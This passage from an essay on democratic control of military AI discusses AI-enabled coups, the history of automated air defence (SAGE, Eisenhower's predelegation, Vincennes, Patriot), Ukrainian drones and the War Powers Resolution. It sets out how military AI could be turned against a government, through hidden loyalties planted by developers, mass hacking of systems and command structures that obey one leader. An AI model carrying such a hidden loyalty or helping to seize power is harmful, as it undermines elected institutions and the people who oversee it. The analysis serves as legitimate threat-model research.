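Lindsay argues that organisations arrive at such numbers through institutions, meaning procedures for hearing opinions, settling disputes and passing on shared values. Commercial AI has done well where institutions are stable and data plentiful. War tends to damage both, because the enemy adapts and people on the same side disagree about its aims. Lindsay therefore expects armies that adopt AI to need more administration, and the AI to work best in conflicts that are already fairly orderly.

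He borrows a checklist of conditions that suit machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. One condition is clear feedback on a clearly defined goal. The 72-hour defence order comes fairly close to meeting it, since a drone either crosses the line or does not. An order to hold captured ground is much further from meeting it, because the occupying force may repel every attack while the town behind it becomes ungovernable. Another condition is that nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the decision was made. Neither order meets this one, because a parliamentary committee investigating a burned bus will want more explanation than a score of 0.9.

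Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he thought nobody could specify or realistically test software for an attack nobody had ever seen. He wrote that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers' trucks from Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. A 72-hour mission would leave some, but the repairs raise a problem of control, because an engineer who adjusts the target recogniser on the second night has changed the system that the cabinet approved.

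Lindsay's description of judgment as a "consummately human task" has dated, since AI agents now plan long pieces of work and weigh options as they go. An agent could propose a figure for *L*, perhaps a better one than a tired minister would. Under Feaver's principle, however, elected civilians have the right to be wrong about *L*, so a better estimate is a reason for them to reconsider their figure but doesn't authorize anyone else to change it.

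### A coup with few people in it

Feaver acknowledges that his model is limited because civilians can punish the military only if it is willing to accept punishment. Coup plotters are not, and one who wins faces no *c* because the people who would have punished him are out of office or in prison. *Agency Theory* argues that foreign organisations can supply some of the missing punishment. Southern African states sent troops into Lesotho in 1998 in response to a suspected coup, and the African Union suspended Mauritania after its coup in 2005. Such measures are unlikely to deter a plotter in a large and well-armed state.

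Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) base their argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* on the fact that coup plotters need other people's help. People have to drive the trucks, hold the television station and arrest the opposition, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If machines can do this work and obey one person, the plotter has nobody to persuade. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be.

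If an illegal order has to pass through five officers, each with an independent 20% chance of blocking it, it gets through with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If only one person has to enter it into a combat control system, and that person is equally likely to refuse, it gets through four times in five. But real officers don't decide independently. They watch each other, and coups often succeed by looking inevitable. If the other four officers copy the first, the chance is back at four in five, so a long chain of command adds protection only if the people in it make up their own minds.

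Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to turn military AI against a government. An army might buy systems whose command structure gives one leader too much authority. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into the software. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might seize many systems at once, or a small group might secretly build a force of its own. The faulty command structure requires the least advanced technology. A president can truthfully say that he is commander in chief and that the systems should obey him. In a crisis, the army might accept systems trained to follow both the president and the law, without settling what they should do when the two conflict.

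The plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, which took 60 soldiers, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which took ten. These examples complicate their argument a little, since a country that ten men can overthrow is already vulnerable without automated forces. Such small coups worked because the rest of the army did not intervene. Automated units that move only on orders from the top would very reliably stay out too. Davidson and colleagues note that a head of state might be able to stop them from intervening even if he could not make them attack.

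They wrote in April 2025 about AI far more capable than what existed then. Models have improved quickly since, but armies still use people to occupy a capital city. How soon the danger becomes practical now depends heavily on which systems armies buy and whose orders those systems follow.

Public debate about autonomous weapons has mostly been about accidents and moral dilemmas on the battlefield, but there is a good case for paying more attention to who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. Armed forces have their own reasons to prevent accidents, because a system that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will eventually hit friendly vehicles, but a president has no comparable reason to want weapons that might refuse his orders.

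Automation might also make some repression less cruel or harder to organise. Machines do not loot, rape or take revenge, and in many massacres the killers went beyond their orders. A ruler can send the crew of an anti-aircraft gun to guard the palace gate, but an automatic missile battery cannot do that job. This obstacle lasts only until the ruler buys ground robots, and a ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse orders has the strongest motive to buy them.

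### Seoul and Beijing

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and a military decree banned all political activity, including the parliament's. Special forces flew to the National Assembly and broke in through the windows. They arrived late because a colonel at the command that guards Seoul had held up their helicopters for more than half an hour when nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he was ordered to go in and drag the legislators out, and that he told his reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. At about one in the morning, 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

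In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. It attributed the speed of the legislators' vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way in which soldiers and police carried out their duties. Few of them had openly refused orders, but they asked for clarification, moved slowly and waited to see what would happen. It is hard to imagine anyone writing such behaviour into an automated force's mission limits. Given the same orders, that force would probably have reached the chamber before the legislators had a quorum.

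The events in Seoul don't fit any simple idea of civilian control. Yoon was an elected civilian and the commander in chief, and in Feaver's terms the officers who stalled were shirking. If civilian control means that the military obeys the most senior civilian, it broke down that night, and South Korean democracy benefited. Kohn's broader standard, on which the military answers to the whole structure of government, fits much better, because the officers obstructed the president and left the legislature free to act.

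In 1989, refusal failed to stop repression in Beijing. That May, China's leaders ordered troops into the city against student-led protests. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men in on a verbal order, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Crowds surrounded the first columns, argued with the soldiers for days and got them to withdraw. On the night of 3 June, the army returned with orders to clear Tiananmen Square. Troops, including the 38th under another commander, shot their way through the streets and killed at least several hundred people. Xu's superiors had replaced him, and thousands of soldiers below him obeyed their orders. China had no elected civilians to obey or defy, so the case bears only on whether refusal stops repression.

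A colonel in Seoul could see on television that parliament was still meeting, and could guess that he might stand trial if he broke it up, whereas soldiers in Beijing faced trial if they refused. Feaver's condition applies here too, except that each officer had to compare the punishment for disobeying with the punishment for obeying. Two cases cannot show how often soldiers refuse, and people remember refusals better than the many occasions when troops fired on a crowd as ordered. Still, the delays in Seoul seem to have mattered, and they came from people in the middle of the chain of command whose jobs, such as clearing a flight, are among the easiest to automate.

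### Lawful orders that soldiers decline

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend refusal in a different setting, where a soldier at war has a lawful target. They assume for the sake of argument that machines follow the laws of war at least as well as people do. Those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but never require it. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot a half-dressed man who was running along the enemy trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a machine built to attack such targets would have shot him. An army of these machines would always use all the force the law permits.

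Shany and Shereshevsky base this argument on a soldier's ability to choose. They value the possibility that a soldier might act differently, even on a whim, because it gives both sides some hope that the outcome isn't settled. Other writers base the argument on compassion, and so have to account for soldiers' anger and cruelty. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that autonomous weapons could outweigh the argument if they greatly reduced suffering, and would weaken it if they imitated human restraint.

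Mission limits could reproduce some of Orwell's restraint. A cabinet can forbid the system to fire at soldiers who are retreating or unarmed, and that rule might spare more people than soldiers' occasional scruples do. But no cabinet will foresee a detail like the one that stopped Orwell, who saw that the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. The argument also has less bearing on civilian control than it first appears to, because nobody had ordered Orwell to shoot that particular man. He used discretion that his superiors had left him.

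Soldiers can also use refusal to thwart an elected government. In March 1914 the British government was trying to introduce home rule in Ireland, and Unionists in Ulster were arming to resist it. At the Curragh, an army camp near Dublin, Brigadier Hubert Gough and 57 officers of his cavalry brigade said they would accept dismissal rather than march north. They disobeyed no order, because their commander had offered them the choice. The war secretary gave Gough a written assurance that the army would not crush political opposition to home rule. The cabinet disowned the assurance and the secretary resigned, but ministers could no longer count on the army to enforce the policy.

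Gough and Cho had the same power to refuse, but Gough used it against an elected government at the Curragh, while Cho used it for an elected parliament in Seoul. MacArthur and Powell belong in the same category as Gough. Anyone who wants to preserve the soldier's ability to refuse has to accept some refusals like Gough's along with those like Cho's. Armies try to keep the good refusals and prevent the bad ones by teaching soldiers to disobey plainly illegal orders and carry out the rest, and engineers could try to give machines the same rule.

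### Who decides what is unlawful

Davidson and colleagues first propose training military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, and having many independent teams test it in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. They also want to divide command. Either many officers would each control a small group of weapons, or large groups would act only when several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Armies would buy from several suppliers whose systems did not all depend on the same AI developer, and would fit each weapon with a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

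Dividing command works only if the approvers are independent, for the same reason as in the chain of five officers. Five approvers whom the president appoints and can dismiss provide little more protection than one. At least some of them would have to answer to parliament or the courts. A court veto is practical for the order that starts a 72-hour mission but much too slow for a decision to fire at a missile. Whoever holds the off-switch could also turn off the units that might have defended parliament.

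The harder problem is deciding what counts as "unlawful". Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for a machine to interpret an unclear rule, and find each of them dangerous. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, it may act on intentions that nobody else can see. If it defers completely to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself. Human soldiers would ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed all the powers of government, but a machine trained to defer would obey it. If the machine relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. They advise testing enormous numbers of odd cases in advance, which is sensible but leaves open who decides whether the machine's answers are correct.

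South Korea shows how hard it would be for a machine to judge whether an order is lawful. The constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands it. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that President Yoon had broken the law by declaring it. A machine would have had a few minutes to decide, working from the declaration and perhaps a memo from the defence ministry's lawyers. It might also have been given false information about the emergency. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to have less context than people and are easier to fool.

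Either governments or companies could set the rules for military AI. Hegseth's "any lawful use" demand in practice favours the government's reading of the law. Davidson and colleagues would put some of the rules into suppliers' contracts and into model specifications, the documents in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. They like contracts partly because a government cannot change the terms alone. That would obstruct a would-be dictator, but it would also give a private firm a veto over an elected government. A company whose model declined to fight in a war parliament had approved would be in much the same position as Gough.

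Narrower rules need less interpretation. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, with an exception for foreign invaders. Defending the border zone would depend on that exception, because the zone lies inside the country and 40,000 of its citizens live there. Somebody must then certify that the people in a given square kilometre are invaders, and a government that wants to crush a revolt will be tempted to certify rebels as invaders.

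An even narrower rule could be based on Carey's map. The cells containing the parliament and the highest court would stay closed to armed machines unless the legislature, which alone would hold the key, opened them. A machine would need to check only its position. If Yoon had sent robots under such a rule, they would have stopped at the Assembly's gate whatever his lawyers had written. The rule would not protect protesters two streets away, and it would bind only machines whose builders had honestly installed it.

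## The record of automated defence and robotic attack

Armed forces automated parts of area defence as early as the 1950s, and in the same decade President Eisenhower authorised officers in advance to fire nuclear weapons at Soviet bombers if they attacked. Robots that attack and take ground are much newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from Ukraine. In most of these cases a person was formally in charge of each shot, but how much that person decided, and how much any elected leader knew, varied widely.

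### SAGE and the people at its consoles

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a committee under the physicist George Valley then found that a low-flying bomber could pass undetected between America's widely spaced radars and reach almost any city. Closing the gaps would take many more radars and a computer that could combine their signals fast enough to direct an interception. The Air Force built this network as SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, and began operating it in 1958.

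Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, described how SAGE's designers divided the work between people and computers. Each centre had a computer that tracked every aircraft in its sector and sent guidance to missiles and fighters. More than a hundred officers and airmen ran the defence of the sector, most of them at consoles connected to the computer. The designers left "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment" to people. SAGE falls just short of being a combat control system because people chose the engagements, though the computer carried out much of the rest.

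At a public lecture recorded in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), Les Earnest, one of the engineers, confirmed that a weapons director had to designate a target and hand it to an intercept director, who then launched a missile or sent a fighter. The historian Paul Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launch.

Two faults could make the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile controlled by SAGE, begin to launch without a real order. Crews could test its electronics by switching to "test" and sending pretend firing commands. Earnest's team discovered that if a crew then switched back to "operate" without resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise and fire. Boeing quickly fixed this fault. Earnest later led the team that certified the Bomarc to carry nuclear warheads, which had to show that no one person could launch it and that an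 accidental launch was extremely unlikely. The team found that if both telephone lines to a launch site failed, the receiver would amplify line noise into random digits, which would produce a firing command in a little over two minutes. The missile also needed a direction, speed and altitude within a fixed time, so it would probably stand up and then shut down. Two weeks after the team reported this, a missile in the suburbs of Washington stood up and shut down in this way.

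A rule that two people must agree protects against a rogue officer, but in this case a bad telephone line could produce the same signal as two people agreeing. The engineers found the fault because they had to look for one during certification, which is a good argument for the adversarial testing that the American directive on autonomous weapons now requires.

SAGE also had an early procedure for changing an approved system in the field. Programmers at a site could make and run an emergency fix but could not change the master tape. They sent the fix to the programming headquarters, which merged it into the next version, typically many months later. Until then, the site ran software that headquarters had not integrated or released.

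Elected leaders knew much less about whether SAGE worked. Edwards put its cost at between four and twelve billion dollars at 1960 prices. Earnest remembered congressmen touring the blue display rooms and leaving convinced that this was how to run a war. Yet he said nobody had required the system to stop any particular kind of bomber attack, and it could not track bombers that jammed its radars. In his first week he asked a colleague what the centre did under jamming, and the colleague replied, "Well, we shut down." Earnest was a disillusioned witness speaking forty years later, but Edwards agreed that SAGE was easy to jam and said its builders had fudged many of the tests. James Wong, who led some of the programmers, had heard that SAGE was 98% reliable, but that figure measures how often the computers were running. Nobody knows how many bombers SAGE would have stopped, because the Soviet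 attack never came. Humans kept strong control of SAGE, but democratic oversight was weak because legislators paid for the system without learning how easily an enemy could disable it.

### Eisenhower's permission in advance

Before nuclear air defence weapons existed, every use of an atomic weapon needed the president's explicit permission. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, MIT's president, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence and to give the military "advance authority" to use them instantly. The panel thought there would be too little time to obtain his approval between detecting enemy bombers and having to fire. On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower signed an advance authorisation for certain emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*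 (2010), which presents documents from a book by the historian Christopher Bright. A declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff order, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, dates the approval to the following day.

A bomber flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute. If officers needed ten minutes to reach the president, explain the radar picture and get an answer, the bomber would be 150 km closer to its target when they fired. The panel wanted to engage bombers as far out as possible, and half a dozen getting through would have been a catastrophe.

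In exchange, Eisenhower gave up the decision about any particular aircraft. He still decided which kind of event would justify firing, but somebody else would judge whether it had occurred. General Earle Partridge, who headed the Continental Air Defense Command, told a magazine in 1957 that he could use any weapon he had "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". The people at the SAGE consoles identified the aircraft. Misidentifying one had once risked sending fighters after an airliner, but could now contribute to a nuclear explosion over North America.

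The arrangement was more defensible than it sounds, because the weapons had small warheads and were for use against aircraft attacking the country. The Killian panel calculated that all of them together would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb, and considered the fallout negligible. Like the order to defend the border zone, the permission took effect only if somebody else attacked. Bright nevertheless raises the possibility that these were among the most dangerous nuclear weapons of the period, because they were so widespread and officers already had permission to fire them. They made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961.

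Eisenhower later gave wider permissions covering attacks on American forces abroad, and he set their limits with more care than most ministers today would give a weapon's software settings. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises an early version from February 1957. Commanders could act only when they could not get a decision from the president or had no time to wait for one. They could not respond to minor attacks, had to use no more weapons than necessary and had to report any use to him immediately. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified final instructions, shows Eisenhower tightening the wording over two years so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that speed might require more delegation.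 He had the defence department meet the commanders to make sure they understood the text the same way.

The wider instructions lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president again. Eisenhower's commanders could gain authority when their communications failed, whereas a drone out of contact on Carey's map loses its permissions when its time limit expires. The Joint Chiefs told commanders to try every available means of finding out whether an attack had taken place, and allowed them to assume one only after establishing that communication was impossible. The rule makes sense if a nuclear strike has destroyed Washington. But it also let commanders take a loss of communication as evidence of war, and the Bomarc's telephone lines show that communications can fail for more ordinary reasons.

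Hardly anyone could check these arrangements. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the wider instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Scholars first wrote about them in the early 1980s, and the text stayed secret until 2001. The air defence authorisation became public sooner because Partridge described it in his interview. Few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported it in October 1958, and the Pentagon then circulated clearer rules against discussing the subject. The government had publicised the weapons themselves, and there was little public opposition. Americans could therefore form a view on the rockets near their towns, but most did not know that an officer might fire them without asking the president.

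Congress depended on the president's goodwill for information. When Secretary of State Herter and the secretary of defense proposed a similar permission for American weapons defending Britain, they offered to inform the congressional committee on atomic energy if and when Eisenhower wished (Herter, 1959). Civilian control was close in that one elected civilian had gone over the text line by line, but there was hardly any democratic oversight.

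The Cuban missile crisis tested whether leaders could withdraw a commander's authority to use nuclear air defence weapons. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs wanted any response to bombers from Cuba to use conventional weapons. General John Gerhart, the air defence commander, reminded them that he already had authority to use nuclear ones and that in most places his Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft units had no other warheads. The Joint Chiefs insisted on conventional weapons around Florida, where a battalion had arrived with 72 conventional missiles, but allowed nuclear ones if events elsewhere pointed to a general attack. An officer in their war room then asked whether Gerhart was right about the rest of the country. He was mostly right, as the reply listed only 34 sites with conventional warheads, two at each. The senior officials who wanted to choose between conventional and nuclear weapons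 had not known that purchasing decisions made years earlier had removed most of the choice.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The airliner climbed slowly along a civilian air corridor. The ship's crew misread the data from Aegis and concluded that the airliner was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft 9 miles from the ship, about seven minutes after takeoff. All 290 people aboard died.

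Aegis can fire by itself under some of its doctrines, but that day the captain decided to fire based on what his officers told him. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that the ship's screens showed the correct information and that at least one other American ship nearby read the same data correctly. The officers repeatedly misreported it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attributed this to severe stress, since the ship was already in a battle and the captain expected an air attack.

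The case counts against the view that a human decision is a sufficient safeguard, because the specific error that led to the missile launch was human. Software that compared successive altitude readings would have found that the aircraft was climbing. It might still have been unable to tell an airliner from a warplane, and the case gives no reason to think that an automatic Aegis would have made fewer mistakes overall.

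No elected leader took part in the decision to fire, and seven minutes would hardly have allowed it. President Reagan received the findings afterwards and agreed with them. The defense secretary approved the results of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and withdrew an administrative censure that the regional command had reported. In Feaver's terms, the chance of detection was close to one, because Aegis had recorded its data, but the punishment was close to zero. The Pentagon published an unclassified account of 53 pages, but Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992, on television, that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which clearly bears on whether the ship should have been fighting there at all.

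### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, a Patriot battery's computer mistook a British plane for a missile, and its crew failed to catch the error. The Patriot is the US Army's main system against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a British Tornado began its descent towards its base at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what followed. The Patriot computer matched the plane's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed a symbol showing one coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, almost certainly because its equipment had lost power without warning the airmen.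 The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

The crew broke no rules. The Pentagon reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The investigators attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers the query. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. Its list is more useful because most of the factors were decisions people had made well before that night.

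The most important factor was the Patriot computer's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement let the crew treat anything the computer labelled an anti-radiation missile as a threat to themselves. Their training stressed general threats, quick reactions and trust in the system, and gave little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

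The board also blamed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery. It therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and perhaps for the same reason it had not loaded a second set of identification codes. This gave the software more influence over the crew, who had little else to go on, although the software operated no more independently than before.

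In April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The three groups were not independent checks on one another because they were looking at the same kind of display. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported another incident, in which an American F-16 pilot realised that a ground radar was targeting him and fired first, disabling a Patriot battery without injuring anyone.

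The general in charge of Army air defence asked Army researchers how his branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives their answer. Over 25 years, engineers automated more and more of Patriot to cope with faster and more varied threats, and left operators the tasks the software could not do. Nobody worked out whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures did not account for this. Crews learned to trust Patriot after its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and their skill in tracking other air traffic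 had deteriorated.

Hawley's account is the best available evidence of how delegation happens. The Patriot crew's job changed "by degrees" from operating a weapon to supervising one, without any single decision to hand over control. A legislature that waits for the military to request permission for an autonomous weapon could see 25 years of upgrades, each with a sensible technical justification, without receiving a request. It is hard to identify a point in Patriot's history when a member of Congress would have known to ask about the change. British ministers were even further removed from these decisions. They answered to Parliament for the Tornado's crew, but the criteria that led Patriot to shoot down the aircraft were in an American computer.

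Settings can also stay in use after the reason for them has gone. MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found the Patriots had operated in a "largely automatic" way suited to heavy missile attacks. The United States had sent 40 batteries and its allies 22, but they brought down only eight or nine Iraqi missiles. The board recommended a system with more operator awareness and control. Adding an operator will not help much if that person accepts whatever label the system displays, which is why Hawley counts supervision as effective only when soldiers really make the decision. The Army's inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

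These cases don't give a reliable error rate. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. If the engagements are treated as independent, such a small sample is statistically compatible with an underlying share anywhere from 2% to 52%. The rate also depends on what is counted. Patriots shot down friendly planes on two of roughly 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000. Neither rate can be used to predict what would happen in a war with more missiles and fewer allied aircraft. Cases like these come to light because the victims were airliner passengers or allied pilots, and nobody kept a similar record of the times a crew correctly overruled the machine or wrongly held its fire.

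### Guidance after the link is lost

The war in Ukraine has put much greater pressure on armies to automate attacks. Drones watch and strike almost anything that moves in a belt that extends, by various estimates, 15 to 25 km on each side of the front. Along 1,000 km of front, the belt covers 30,000 to 50,000 square km, at least 75 times the area of the border zone in the earlier example. Soldiers who cross it in vehicles are likely to be hit, so commanders have a strong reason to send machines instead.

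Pilots fly most small attack drones by watching a video feed. Jamming often cuts the feed in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's transmitters. Developers therefore added software that lets the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen, then tracks its shape and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. A person has still chosen the target, so a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here. But once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, and the software may drift onto something that looks similar.

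Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the higher rate, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from between five and ten. These figures are rough and do not come from controlled trials, but even half the improvement would persuade most commanders to use the guidance.

Both sides also counter jamming without greater autonomy, by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but its wide use shows that an army under extreme pressure may choose a technical solution that keeps a person in charge, if one is available and cheap.

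In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone said the drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. These accounts come from a manufacturer and a wartime enemy, and neither establishes how often the drones killed anyone without a person choosing the target. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. Soldiers marked a target area, and a handful of drones coordinated among themselves which would strike and when. The company said a person still authorised the use of force. The software comes close to a combat control system, but only for a single short strike.

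Elected leaders can be closely involved even when software finishes the attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones, hidden in lorries, to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and the service said that some drones that lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route. President Zelensky, who oversaw the operation personally, said it had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. He knew the targets and the purpose well beforehand, whereas Reagan could not have known in advance that Flight 655 would be shot down.

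Ukraine's civilian leaders have mostly made decisions about organisation and money. In February 2024 Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, and the government has funded developers through a state programme called Brave1. Parliament has repeatedly renewed martial law, about 90 days at a time, but it does not seem to have passed a law on what a weapon may do without human approval or how long it may operate without contact with its operator. Commanders and manufacturers have therefore settled much of this at the front. Ukrainian law also bars national elections under martial law, so voters cannot respond at the polls.

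### Positions that robots have taken

In December 2024, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of machines and no infantry. Some of the ground robots carried machine guns, while others laid or cleared mines. Soldiers controlled them remotely, and the attack took a great deal of human coordination.

In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a fortified position and its defenders in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. Pilots struck the position with flying drones and drove a robot loaded with explosives into it. When a second robot approached, the surviving Russians surrendered, and drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. In April 2026 Zelensky said that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position, and that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months.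 Such robots mostly haul supplies and evacuate the wounded, so the total is a poor measure of how often they attack.

Robots have also held ground. Ukrainian soldiers reported that a robot armed with a heavy machine gun defended a position for 45 days, though it had to leave regularly for ammunition and maintenance. Its operators watched through its cameras from a shelter and decided when to fire.

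These reports come mainly from the units involved and from their president, who have good reason to publicise successes but not failures. They show that an army can sometimes take a small position without exposing its infantry, but not that software can conduct the attack. In the accounts that describe how the machines were controlled, people drove the robots and flew the drones remotely, and people selected the targets.

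There is no fully delegated conquest mission on the public record, meaning one in which the software chooses and times the attacks itself until it holds the ground. Separate systems do parts of this, such as drones that divide up targets and robots that guard a trench. The surrender in July 2025 gives some idea of the human judgment such a mission would lack. The Russians held up a piece of cardboard saying that they wanted to give up, and a soldier watching the robot's video understood it and did not set off the second charge.

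## What legislatures can authorise, forbid and pay for

No legislature has voted on whether software may seize territory, but existing laws would apply if a government used it that way. A legislature can require its approval before force is used, forbid a weapon or a way of using it, or refuse funding. The US Congress has tried all three on weapons that need little human help. Germany's parliament has a much stronger right to approve military operations than Congress does, and that right would be harder to avoid by sending machines instead of troops.

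### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after years of war in Vietnam and secret bombing in Cambodia. A president who sends American forces into "hostilities" without a declaration of war must report it to Congress within 48 hours. The resolution requires him to stop 60 days after he reports, or after the report falls due, unless Congress has voted to let him continue. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

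The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that drafted it chose the word over "armed conflict" because it considered "hostilities" somewhat broader, and meant it to include confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, Ford administration lawyers proposed a narrower definition that required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Under that definition, attacks on people who cannot return fire may not count as hostilities.

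The narrow reading mattered in 2011, when President Obama joined an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. He reported to Congress on 21 March, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May without congressional authorisation. American aircraft kept flying until October. In June the administration told Congress that the operation involved no "sustained fighting or active exchanges of fire with hostile forces", no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation stayed below the threshold because the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. The Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had reportedly advised Obama that the law did apply. The political scientist Peter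 Singer later counted at least 146 American drone strikes in the campaign.

On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the Libyan operation, but it also voted 238 to 180 against cutting off most of the operation's funding, so Congress did not settle the matter. Ten members of the House sued the president, but a judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

The Trump administration made the argument again in 2025, with fewer conditions. On 2 September American forces killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs, and President Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later. By 3 November, when the 60 days ran out, there had been at least 13 more attacks and over 60 deaths, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. The Daily Herald reported that T. Elliot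 Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes could continue without their approval.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* quotes a senior official's reasoning. The official said that "even at its broadest", the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones carried out most of the strikes, flying from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone aboard. The official also cited Justice Department opinions from the Reagan and Clinton years, according to Roll Call (2025).

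The 2025 statement rests almost entirely on one of the four limits Koh had relied on, the exposure of American personnel. Oddly, this means Congress has less say over the killing as it becomes more one-sided.

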